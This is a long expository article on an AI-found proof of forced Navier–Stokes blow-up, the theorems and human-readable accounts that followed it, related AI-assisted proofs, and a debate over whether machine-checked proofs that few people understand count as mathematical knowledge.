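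This argument covers points near the axis, and a similar one works for points far from it. The rest of the proof shows that when the stretching is this weak, the swirl grows more slowly than any power of 1/τ and the total squared vorticity stays bounded, which prevents a blow-up. Constantin and colleagues had already used most of this strategy for flows that shrink equally in all directions. In those flows the radial friction disappears from the limit too, so the new work was mainly handling the friction that remains in this case.

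### What this means for the unforced problem

For any flow that keeps both features, the theorem rules out a natural way to get an unforced blow-up, which is to start shortly before time 1, when OpenAI's vortex is already spinning, and switch off the force. If the force were zero throughout some ball around the singular point, for however short a time before the blow-up, the speed would stay bounded there. OpenAI's force becomes extremely weak near that point, but it can't vanish throughout a ball around it.

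Constantin and colleagues also found an obstacle with a shorter argument, which doesn't depend on the growth rates or the symmetry of the core. OpenAI's fluid only swirls in the exterior, so its vertical velocity is zero throughout a region, but the slight upward bias j makes that velocity nonzero on the axis. An analytic velocity can't have both properties, so an unforced version would need a different exterior as well.

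These two obstacles depend on quantities being exactly zero. A flow could avoid the first with extremely weak pulses in the core and the second with a faint vertical motion in the exterior. Constantin and colleagues say they don't know how to replace exact symmetry in the core with approximate symmetry. An unforced blow-up could therefore still look very much like OpenAI's.

Another result in the paper also covers approximately symmetric flows and doesn't require an analytic force. The velocity is v + w, where v is the angular mean and w is the non-axisymmetric part, which in OpenAI's flow consists of the pulses. Averaging the equations around the axis removes every term with a single factor of w, so w affects the mean flow only through the average of −(w·∇)w, which acts like an additional force. If w and its first three derivatives stayed bounded, this additional force and its first two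 derivatives would too. The mean flow would then be axisymmetric with a well-behaved force, and the argument above shows that such a flow can't blow up within these growth bounds.

So w must become rough, meaning that w itself or one of its first three derivatives becomes infinite. OpenAI's pulses do this, since they become faster and finer without limit. Any blow-up with these growth rates and a smooth force must have a rough non-axisymmetric part, whether or not its core is exactly symmetric, so the pulses are more than a repair that keeps the force smooth. This also partly answers whether a different force would have prevented the singularity, since an analytic force could not have produced a flow of this kind.

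### How much of the proof they needed

The theorem would be true even if OpenAI's proof were wrong, because it concerns any flow with the stated features. The manuscript is needed only to show that OpenAI's flow has those features. Constantin and colleagues collect the relevant statements in an appendix, with page numbers, and write that they "do not claim to have verified the correctness of the construction".

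They had to derive the two features from results in the manuscript. The manuscript bounds the background flow and the corrections at each stage separately, so they combined these bounds into one for the final velocity. They also deduced that the final flow is axisymmetric throughout the core. Scott Armstrong and Tuomo Kuusi then compared the properties in the appendix with the Lean code.

The three mathematicians write that they used AI most heavily for "deciphering the statements of the OpenAI paper", with help from Claude and ChatGPT. They wrote a six-page sketch of the main proof themselves, then had the AI systems expand it into a full manuscript, and they report checking every computation. All three specialize in these equations, yet they wanted help just to extract the properties of the flow, which supports the complaints that readers made to NPR.

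The theorem by Constantin and colleagues is much better evidence of understanding than one that only uses the existence of a blow-up, because they had to recognize which of the manuscript's many features conflict with an analytic force. Their work explains why the vortex needs rough pulses, but readers still have to go to the manuscript or to Lei and Ren to learn why the pulses are enough.

### How small the force can be

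Cao and colleagues, who placed shrunken copies of OpenAI's solution inside other flows, also worked out how small a force can be and still cause a blow-up. The answer depends on how one measures the force. They add up its strength over time, and a number s sets how much fine detail counts. With s = 0, fine detail gets no extra weight, and with s = 1, the measure includes first derivatives.

Shrinking OpenAI's flow by a factor ε multiplies the size of the force by about ε^(1/2−s). A copy 100 times smaller needs a force about one-tenth as large if s = 0, the same size if s = 1/2, and ten times as large if s = 1. The copy's force is a million times stronger at its peak than the original, but it lasts only 1/10,000 as long and acts on a millionth of the volume.

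For a fluid that starts at rest, Cao and colleagues prove that the threshold is exactly s = 1/2. When s < 1/2, any smooth force can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that it causes a breakdown by a given time. When s ≥ 1/2, this fails because sufficiently small forces never cause a breakdown. This fits with the result of Constantin and colleagues, because the force can be arbitrarily close to zero in the weaker measures but can't be exactly zero near the singular point.

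Given any smooth flow and any fixed grid, Cao and colleagues can construct a flow that blows up but has the same average velocity and force in every grid cell at all times before the singularity. A simulation that receives only the grid averages of the starting velocity and the force therefore cannot distinguish the two flows.

The constructions rely on OpenAI's main theorem, while the proof that small forces are harmless at s = 1/2 and above uses older results. According to the paper, GPT Astra helped develop and check the arguments and draft the text, and Codex helped with revision.

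### Comparisons with older ideas

Mathematicians have long looked for conditions that guarantee a smooth flow. Bouzekri (2026), in *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations*, proves four new ones and uses OpenAI's flow as a test case. Because that flow blows up, it must violate all four conditions, and it is interesting to see by how much.

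The first condition concerns the local Reynolds number, |u|²/(ν|ω|), where ω is the vorticity. It compares how fast the flow carries momentum with how fast viscosity smooths it out. If this number stays below 4/(3√3), about 0.77, wherever the vorticity is large, the flow can't blow up. In the core of OpenAI's flow, the number grows like τ^(−δ/2), the same slow factor as the angular momentum. So for flows with a smooth force, the condition can't be relaxed to allow growth at this rate.

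Bouzekri also compares the pressure with friction. Apart from the effect of the force, the top speed in a fluid can rise only where the fluid gains energy by moving towards lower pressure faster than friction removes it. In OpenAI's flow the gain and the loss are of the same order, and the energy gained comes from fluid spiralling in towards the low pressure on the axis. The proofs of the four conditions don't use the manuscript, but the comparisons with OpenAI's flow do, and Bouzekri describes these comparisons as leading-order consequences of the construction and "not complete proofs".

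A comparison with an older exact solution was less successful. Duraiswami and Nail Gumerov derived their 1998 flow between porous cylinders by assuming that the vertical velocity changes linearly with height. This reduces the Navier–Stokes equations to one ordinary differential equation for the radial velocity, which determines the rest of the flow. Duraiswami found that the assumption fails in the coordinates of OpenAI's collapsing vortex, so the old solution doesn't apply there despite the resemblance. He instead computed a new family of flows between porous walls that contract with the vortex.

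These are numerical results, not theorems, and they use the manuscript's leading-order equations without the pulses. Duraiswami says Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and tested the code and drafted the paper under his direction. He proposes an experiment with a porous-walled chamber, but found nothing to suggest that a real fluid could reach the blow-up.

### Looking for a blow-up without a force

Two other papers approach the unforced problem without using OpenAI's construction. In *The Positive Defect Problem*, Petrillo and Glimm (2026) propose searching by computer for a flow that starts smooth and loses more energy than viscosity can account for. A flow that stays smooth never does this, so an example would prove that blow-up occurs. They show that such a loss happens exactly when, on average over some period, energy passes through every sufficiently fine scale at no less than one fixed positive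 rate.

In the paper's simulations of ordinary turbulence, the energy transfer lasted long enough but didn't reach fine enough scales, because viscosity absorbed the energy first. The target is also harder than it needs to be, since a flow might blow up without any such loss. OpenAI's flow would be a poor model for this search, because a force acts on it and the energy in its core tends to zero. The announcement prompted the paper, but the results draw little on the proof. An AI research agent helped with the computations, the main argument and its Lean verification. The Lean code covers the logical steps about sequences and functions but assumes the facts about fluids.

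In *Cascade Mechanisms for Navier-Stokes Blow-up*, Cheskidov, Dai and Palasek (2026) study a mechanism closer to OpenAI's in a much simpler model. The model replaces the fluid with a list of numbers X₁, X₂, X₃, …, where X_k is the strength of the motion at a scale of about 2^(−k). Each scale exchanges energy only with its neighbours. They announce a theorem that this model can blow up with no force, starting with only finitely many nonzero numbers, and leave the full proof to a companion paper.

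The main interaction makes X_(k+1) grow at a rate proportional to X_k·X_(k+1), so it can't start X_(k+1) growing from zero. A second interaction, 100,000 times weaker and proportional to X_k², starts the growth. Giving X_(k+1) a small initial value wouldn't work, because viscosity would wear it away before X_(k+1) was due to grow. In the computed example, a measure of size that the natural scaling leaves unchanged grows like the time remaining before blow-up to the power −0.020. The blow-up is therefore only slightly faster than the natural rate, and Cheskidov and colleagues call its features "comparable" to those of OpenAI's.

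In OpenAI's flow, a tiny outside force starts each pulse and the vortex then amplifies it. In the model, strong growth also follows a weak start, but the larger scales provide that start themselves. The model is a list of numbers, not a fluid, so it doesn't show that a real vortex can do this. It does suggest one way to replace the force, which is for the vortex to produce the small disturbances that it later amplifies.

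## Related proofs that people could explain

Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years building blow-ups by hand from a chain of finer and finer scales. When someone asked Córdoba what he had to set against ChatGPT and Claude, he answered "I have Luis", according to Gamburd, and called their method "pencil and paper". Alpöge and Buckmaster then extended the method with AI tools. People could explain the method's main idea from the start, and it was easier to explain than OpenAI's proof.

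### Layers that amplify finer layers

The method is simplest for the porous-media equation, which describes a fluid of uneven density seeping through a material like sand. Heavier parts sink, lighter parts rise, and the density at any moment determines the velocity everywhere. The density stays bounded, so blow-up means that it becomes infinitely steep.

*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM blow-up to uniformly space-time smooth forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) starts from a density that alternates between high and low in parallel stripes. This pattern moves fluid only along the stripes. Because the density is constant along each stripe, the motion leaves the pattern unchanged.

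If we now add a second set of stripes, much finer and fainter, at right angles to the first, fluid moves along the new stripes too. This takes it across the old ones, into regions of different density. If the old pattern has the right orientation, each heavy new stripe draws in heavier fluid, which makes it heavier still. The new pattern then grows exponentially, and faster if the old one is steeper.

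The old flow also turns the new stripes as they grow. Once they are nearly parallel to the old ones, fluid moving along them no longer crosses the old pattern, and the growth fades. By then the density is steepest in the new layer, which can amplify an even finer third layer. Each layer needs less time than the one before, so infinitely many can grow before time 1.

A layer with frequency λ ends up with a height of about λ^(β−1), where β is a small positive number. Its steepness is its height times its frequency, or about λ^β. With β = 0.1, a layer of frequency 10^20 has a height of 10^(−18) and a steepness of 100. At frequency 10^40, the height is 10^(−36), but the steepness is 10,000.

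As Tao wrote on the night the pair released their results, this method has "barely any feedback" from the fine layers to the coarse ones. A reader can therefore take the coarse flow as given and study one new layer at a time. OpenAI's flow doesn't separate as neatly, because the vortex can't collapse in the required way unless the pulses act back on it. This makes the OpenAI proof harder for anyone to explain.

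### Keeping the force smooth

A new layer doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, and its residual becomes part of the force. Alpöge and colleagues build each layer as a sum of many terms, each of which corrects the error left by the terms before it. The layer then adds at most λ^(−1/4) to the force, and the same bound holds for a number of the force's derivatives that depends on β.

| β | Terms in each layer | Derivatives with this bound |
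|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1/80 | 6,400 | 10 |
| 1/160 | 25,600 | 30 |
| 1/320 | 102,400 | 70 |

A smooth force needs bounds on derivatives of every order, so β has to shrink towards zero. But a smaller β makes a layer of given frequency less steep and requires control of more derivatives of the existing density. The authors therefore keep β fixed for several layers, until they control those derivatives, and then halve it. The frequencies rise so quickly that the steepness λ^β still grows without bound.

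Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved blow-up for this equation in the infinite plane, with a force that was smooth in space. They expected that the force could also be smooth in time, but didn't prove it. Alpöge and colleagues prove blow-up with a force that is smooth in both space and time, for periodic flows. Before adding each layer, they remove the finest detail from the existing density so that the next estimates don't require derivatives they haven't bounded. They include the resulting error in the force as well.

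### Shortening a machine draft

The same three authors say that Claude first picked out the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof and reproduced the argument. It then generated an "overly complicated" version of the new result, set in the infinite plane and close in structure to the older proof. The authors shortened this with their own ideas, some inspired by convex integration, and with more help from the models.

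Moving to periodic flows was probably one of the simplifications, because a single striped wave is then an exact solution. In the infinite plane, the proof would have had to cut the wave off at a distance and deal with the resulting error from the first step.

The authors wrote most of the paper's introduction themselves and produced the rest of the paper with Claude and Codex. They left the models to keep track of the constants and the order of the induction, and mainly contributed judgement about how the argument should go. In the paper, they say which ideas are new and which belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and they explain why β has to shrink but can't do so at every step. Gómez-Serrano had found that OpenAI's manuscript lacked this kind of guidance.

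In this documented case, people turned a machine's draft into a readable proof, but the conditions were favourable. A human proof of a very similar theorem already existed, and the pair had longer to work on the porous-media result because they reached it before their breakthrough on the Euler equations in August.

### Two harder equations and a phone call

The other two results that Alpöge and Buckmaster released on 7 September are for the Boussinesq equations in two dimensions and the Euler equations in three. The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid whose weight depends on its temperature. Córdoba and two coauthors (2025) had already found a blow-up for them, driven by what they call an infinite chain of "degenerate" pendula, but their force had only about 1.15 derivatives, where the fractional part measures how smooth the first derivative is. For the Euler equations, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa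 had reached just under 1.5 derivatives. Alpöge and Buckmaster's forces have derivatives of every order in both results.

*Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* starts with a fluid at rest, with colder fluid above warmer fluid near one point. If some of the warm fluid moves up a little, it enters colder surroundings, and buoyancy pushes it up further. This instability amplifies the layers. In the Euler flow, which is axisymmetric with swirl, the outward push on spinning fluid can have the same effect as buoyancy.

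Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call, according to Gamburd. Tao called it "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Later that night, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that a blow-up for Navier–Stokes itself, with a smooth force and perhaps even without one, now looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

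Gamburd considers a proof fully legible if someone can explain its gist aloud in half an hour, whatever tools helped to find it, and for him this distinguishes Alpöge and Buckmaster's work from OpenAI's. He draws the contrast too sharply, because he compares a spoken summary of one proof with the full text of another. Alpöge and Buckmaster's Euler proof was easy to summarize but hard to read, and Buckmaster called the written version "AI slop". OpenAI's manuscript also contains a fairly clear summary of its mechanism. Tao, who listened to the spoken summary, was also exceptionally well prepared to follow it and immediately compared the method with convex integration.

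The call still let Tao ask questions of someone who had worked through the argument, which readers of OpenAI's manuscript couldn't do. OpenAI's researchers had organized the search for their proof, but by the company's account the agents had found the ideas.

### The credit dispute and the rush to publish

Alpöge and Buckmaster released the Euler and Boussinesq proofs in rough form because OpenAI had heard about their progress. Four days earlier, Buckmaster had told a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair would not rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished paper, because they wanted people to read a proper mathematical argument first. The porous-media paper promised complete human-readable proofs of both results and asked the community for patience.

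Scientific American reported that, according to Buckmaster, rumours of the pair's work led OpenAI to focus on blow-up with a smooth force. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's private Codex sessions.

OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort but denies looking at the pair's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". The mathematics partly supports him, because although both methods use a coarse flow to amplify fine oscillations, one uses a chain of layers with little feedback and the other uses a single vortex that depends on its pulses. This doesn't settle whether the rumours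 led OpenAI to try a smooth force.

The dispute may also have delayed an explanation of OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says that the company offered him sole authorship of a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, with an acknowledgement that its model had solved the problem, and that Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge because he works for Anthropic. Buckmaster refused. He had spent a year on blow-up with a smooth force, and on better terms he might have started explaining the proof in September. Lei and Ren explained it instead, and finished in November.

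Tao wrote on 3 September that Navier–Stokes had until recently been on course to become an "AI-assisted success story", in which AI tools would help solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress. Alpöge and Buckmaster's project was close to that. They built on ideas that people already understood, used AI to extend them, and meant to spend weeks on the explanation.

### A proof that AI found and experts explained

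In November 2026, experts explained a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that used a strategy from an AI system. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each either 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs.

Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup whose system found the proof, gives this example:

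f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The other three influences are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The conjecture says that if a polynomial of degree d stays between 0 and 1 and has variance v, then some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. The bound has to depend on the degree. The result of a majority vote among about a million random bits has high variance, but each bit has an influence of only about 0.0008, and the polynomial for the vote has a very high degree.

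Aaronson and Ambainis wanted the result because it implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer readings of the input than an ordinary computer. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input's bits. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value, and repeating until the polynomial is almost constant.

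Turturean (2026) writes in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that AI models produced the mathematical statements. Turturean chose the problem, built the system and ran it with a non-public Anthropic model. The model had a complete proof during the third day. Lean accepted the proof, and the company announced it on 6 November. Within days, four theoretical computer scientists explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

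Their explanation begins with a fractional certificate, which assigns a weight to each bit of a given input. To change the polynomial's value by some amount, one has to flip bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. In the example, when all four bits are 0, the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 work, and they add up to 0.8. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already shown that for a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1, every input has a certificate whose weights add up to at most a constant times d². Blanc and colleagues point out that the rest of the proof doesn't use the degree.

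The new part is an inequality for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Replace f by the question of whether f is greater than 0.5. The answer is yes exactly when x₄ = 1, so a weight of 1 on that bit is a certificate for every input. The inequality says that some bit's influence is at least

4 × (average of 1/cost, counting only yes inputs) × (average of 1/cost, counting only no inputs).

Here each average is ½ because half the inputs count and each has a cost of 1. The bound is therefore 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, which equals the influence of x₄ on the answer. To get back to the original polynomial, the proof averages over many thresholds instead of using only 0.5.

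Blanc and colleagues also accepted a weaker bound to make the proof simpler. Up to constants, their bound on the influence is v^8/d^12, while Turturean's is v^(5/2)/d^6. For v = 0.1 and d = 10, these are 10^(−20) and about 3 × 10^(−9). Any fixed power is enough to prove the conjecture, so the weaker bound still works. The AI system's first complete proof also had exponents 8 and 12, which the system later improved.

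One step of the proof remains somewhat mysterious. It needs a way of pairing up inputs with certain properties, and the proof deduces that one exists from the fact that a particular determinant isn't zero. Turturean lists a direct construction of the pairing as an open question.

Aaronson (2026) wrote on 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had checked it and other experts had gone through and understood it.

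### Why some proofs were easier to explain

People can evidently explain a proof even if they didn't devise its strategy. Even when people choose the strategy, the proof may not be readable. Alpöge and Buckmaster chose the strategy for their Euler paper, and Buckmaster was still ashamed of it.

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof had several other advantages. Turturean's paper is about 60 pages long, about a third as long as OpenAI's manuscript. It deals with finite strings of bits, so it needs no infinite sequence of corrections. Its main steps are inequalities that take a line or two to state and extend known results. Its first readers were unusually well prepared because in August they had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers.

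They also had a head start, because Physical Superintelligence sent them the proof before announcing it and suggested that they write the exposition. Anthropic's public models also helped with the exposition. Aaronson, who put the two teams in touch, had known about the proof for several weeks. OpenAI released its manuscript only three days after its agents found the proof. Readers therefore understood the two results at different speeds partly because of how the finders released them.

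Experts don't always make quick progress. OpenAI's October release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, spent one evening with the paper. She wrote that it was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", in messages that her husband, Aaronson, published. She also found its central construction completely new and bizarre, whereas the Aaronson–Ambainis proof combines ideas that specialists already knew. Blanc and colleagues had much more time than one evening, so her first impression may change.

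Alpöge and Buckmaster's later work is a closer comparison because the people and the kind of tools are almost the same. On 20 November, Tao listed new results in order of how well people had "digested" them. The first was a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up without a force. The second was Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced singularity for Navier–Stokes. Both relied heavily on AI, so human involvement alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Viscosity makes the second problem harder, and Alpöge and Buckmaster may have had less time to write it up.

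The unforced Euler result also shows how much time can matter. In early September, OpenAI's agents proved blow-up for the same unforced equations in about 50 hours. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu's readable proof appeared more than ten weeks later, and they could draw on years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

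## Whether a checked proof that few people understand counts as knowledge

Mathematicians who accept OpenAI's theorem because of the Lean check know that a smooth force can drive a fluid to infinite speed, and hardly anyone denies this. People disagree about whether this is the kind of knowledge mathematics is for, and whether the field should accept a theorem before someone can explain it.

### The case that something is missing

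Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, made the fullest case in September. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why a statement is true, from a certificate, which makes the statement certain without showing why. Euclid's proofs are demonstrations because a reader can follow them back to the axioms, while OpenAI's Lean code is a certificate.

Gamburd argues that people who believe a theorem only because of a certificate hold it on authority, as medieval Christians held articles of faith. He thinks the harm is done when journals publish such a theorem, prize committees reward it and other mathematicians build on it. One objection is that mathematicians rely every day on theorems they have never checked. Gamburd compares this trust to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training can ask to see the demonstration, whereas an article of faith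 has none.

The comparison with faith goes too far, because anyone can rerun Lean's check and so believe the theorem without trusting OpenAI. Gamburd, by contrast, says the authority here is Lean's checker together with the company that owns the AI system.

His distinction is sound without the comparison, and others had drawn it long before. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer and Fields Medalist William Thurston (1994) wrote that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt. He gave the derivative as an example of what understanding involves. One can think of it as a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under a powerful microscope. These ideas lead people to different questions,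 but the differences tend to disappear once someone writes down a formal definition.

Thurston also described how he had damaged a field by proving too much too quickly. In the 1970s he proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style few could follow. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject, though many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed the difficulty of his papers and the lack of credit left for others. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he concluded. AI companies could drive mathematicians away from many fields at once if they release hard-to-read proofs.

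Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and Fields Medalist, defines a proof as "an argument compelling consensus" in essays that Gamburd quotes. Mathematicians can agree that a proof is valid without each repeating the work, which is unusual among scholars. OpenAI's proof did well by Venkatesh's definition, since the Lean check produced agreement within days. But he also includes communicability in his definition of mathematics. A Lean check gets people to agree that a theorem is true, but not on which ideas in it matter or what to study next.

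*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that administrators and funders may conclude from results like this one that they no longer need to pay for human understanding.

### The case for accepting the theorem first

Several mathematicians think that AI has mainly changed the order of events, so that understanding comes after the proof instead of before it. Scott Armstrong, who helped compare OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean code, expected people to understand the proof within weeks, according to Gamburd. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist at Cambridge, wrote on 17 September that AI write-ups are bad but not unreadable, and "almost certainly a temporary annoyance".

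Knowing an answer is useful even before anyone can explain it, because people stop trying to prove the opposite. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discusses an example from August. Suppose every two people in a group are joined by a line in one of k colours. If the group is large enough, some three people must be joined by lines of a single colour. Many mathematicians believed that the size needed grows exponentially with k, but OpenAI proved that it grows faster. Mathematicians can now stop trying to prove the exponential bound, just as they can stop trying to prove that smoothly forced fluids always stay smooth. They can instead ask which forces leave fluids smooth, as Constantin and colleagues did within days.

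A certificate also helps the people who write the explanation. When they reach an obscure step, they can assume that the theorem is true and that some valid argument exists, even if the written one needs repair. Without a certificate, experts can understand a proof's main ideas and still be wrong about whether it works. Thurston's own example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its high-level ideas long before they could check the details. The 1993 version had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994.

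Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized mathematicians for announcing results without full proofs and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but said it drew attention away from the need for reliable proofs in the written record. A Lean certificate provides the reliability they wanted.

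Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further than Gowers or Armstrong. In a passage Gamburd quotes, he says anyone who values mathematical truth "independently of our ability to understand it" should welcome these results. M. Levent Doğan of Munich asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining unable to explain them.

In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects AI explanations to improve but sees a danger in that. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled. An AI that polishes every step equally removes these signs, and the result may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao recalls being frustrated by Jean Bourgain's papers as a young mathematician, but learning how Bourgain thought by working through them.

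Gowers thinks people could digest AI proofs, but fears that the institutions that support this work may disappear. The optimistic view assumes there will still be specialists with the time and desire to explain what machines have proved.

### Whether certainty and understanding used to coincide

Gamburd writes that for three centuries, apart from a handful of contested exceptions, at least one mathematician understood every result that mathematics had certified. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives a plausible reason for this. When people could confirm a result only by reading its proof, they gained some understanding of it as they checked.

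But Gamburd's notes include substantial exceptions. In 1970 Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported a computer result in number theory and said that no reader could verify it by reading a written proof. He thought it should be described as an experiment. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof fills about 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. No single person has read them all, though specialists understand each part.

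The clearest exception is a 2016 computer proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek about triples of whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. The proof shows that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. It takes up almost 200 terabytes. A program checked it, but nobody has read it, and it gives no reason why the limit is 7,825.

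Even a proof written by hand could convince readers that a theorem was true without helping them understand why. In 1932 Hermann Weyl complained of long chains of formal reasoning "which we traverse blindly, link by link", and said that mathematicians first want to understand the idea of the proof.

People can also understand why something is probably true without being able to prove it. Gowers gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, and there are half a million ways to write a million as a sum of two positive whole numbers. Thousands of these sums should therefore consist of two primes. Mathematicians have had this explanation for about a century, but it is not a proof.

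So the three-century claim is wrong as stated. It is more defensible to say that when a famous theorem became certain, someone could usually explain the strategy of its proof and answer questions about it. That was not true of OpenAI's proof on 8 September. The manuscript outlined its strategy, but no person had worked it out. The same had already happened with less famous problems. Tao noted in August that a website for Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had yet volunteered to vouch for.

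### Four precedents

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns. They then used a computer to show that none of these patterns can occur in such a map, so no map needs five colours. A person can follow this strategy in a few minutes, but checking the cases took about 1,200 hours of computer time. In 1978 Haken asked who wanted to see the full proof, which he said the computer could print on perhaps 30,000 pages.

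Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also combined a human strategy with a large computation. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. In 2014 his Flyspeck project finished formally checking the whole proof by computer. By then, people had been able to explain the strategy for 16 years.

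Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture used no computer. The conjecture says that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman posted three papers totaling about 70 pages between November 2002 and July 2003. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted complete notes on them in May 2006, three and a half years after the first paper. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account in June, and John Morgan and Gang Tian posted another, more than 400 pages long, in July.

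| Proof | Released | Confirmed | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Computer handled the cases in 1976 | Strategy from the start |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Formal check in 2014 | Strategy from the start |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2002–2003 | By 2006 | In full by mid-2006 |
| Dividing 1 to 7,825 | 2016 | Program checked it in 2016 | Search method only |
| Forced Navier–Stokes blow-up | 8 September 2026 | Lean check on release | Lei–Ren account, September to November 2026 |

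Perelman's case is the best support for Gowers and Armstrong. Readers needed years to write out his proof, which was of similar importance, and nobody concluded that it was beyond human understanding. Lei and Ren finished their account of OpenAI's proof 58 days after its release, but they had AI tools, and a computer had already confirmed the theorem. Perelman's readers had to decide whether his proof was right while they were expanding it, but they could question Perelman, who lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003.

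An older example shows how much mathematicians can still have to learn after a proof. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that determines which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots, such as x⁵ = 2 but not x⁵ = x + 1. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Mathematicians can therefore accept an answer long before they have the best explanation of it, but to find that explanation they have to keep looking after the problem is officially solved.

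### Gowers's test

In his August post, Gowers proposed a sign that AI had reached human level on a much wider class of problems. The AI would prove theorems by methods that are new, surprising and hard to find by accident, but that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". His example was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three points along each side, without any three lying on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). Earlier upper bounds were only slightly better than 3ⁿ. A proof of a few pages reduced the bound to about 2.76ⁿ, and mathematicians soon applied the method to other problems.

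Gowers meant this as a test of what AI can do, but Gamburd also uses it to ask whether people can understand a method, not just check it. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly applied the test to OpenAI's 166-page proof.

The Lei–Ren account makes the central idea seem fairly natural. A purely axisymmetric flow can't collapse this way, so something else must carry angular momentum between radii, and waves amplified by the vortex itself are a reasonable candidate. The flow's slight upward bias looks arbitrary at first but has a clear purpose. The annulus seems less natural, because even in the rewritten version its eight intervals and fine ripple read more like devices that work than steps a reader would expect.

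The proof is weaker on novelty because its main ingredients were already known, although their combination is new. The blow-up also fits a pattern Gowers had noticed, in which AI's most famous successes are mostly examples or counterexamples. He suspected that such successes came from wide knowledge and a very large number of attempts, and OpenAI had about 10,000 agents looking for the blow-up. None of the new theorems described earlier uses the pulses to produce a blow-up in another equation. There is therefore little sign yet of the kind of activity that followed the cap-set proof, although three months is a short time in which to expect it.

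### Sarnak's test

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist in Princeton, proposed a harder test in a lecture in January 2025 and again in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026. He named it after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. A theorem prover would be given only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan originally stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true.

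The conjecture is easy to state. Multiply out the infinite product

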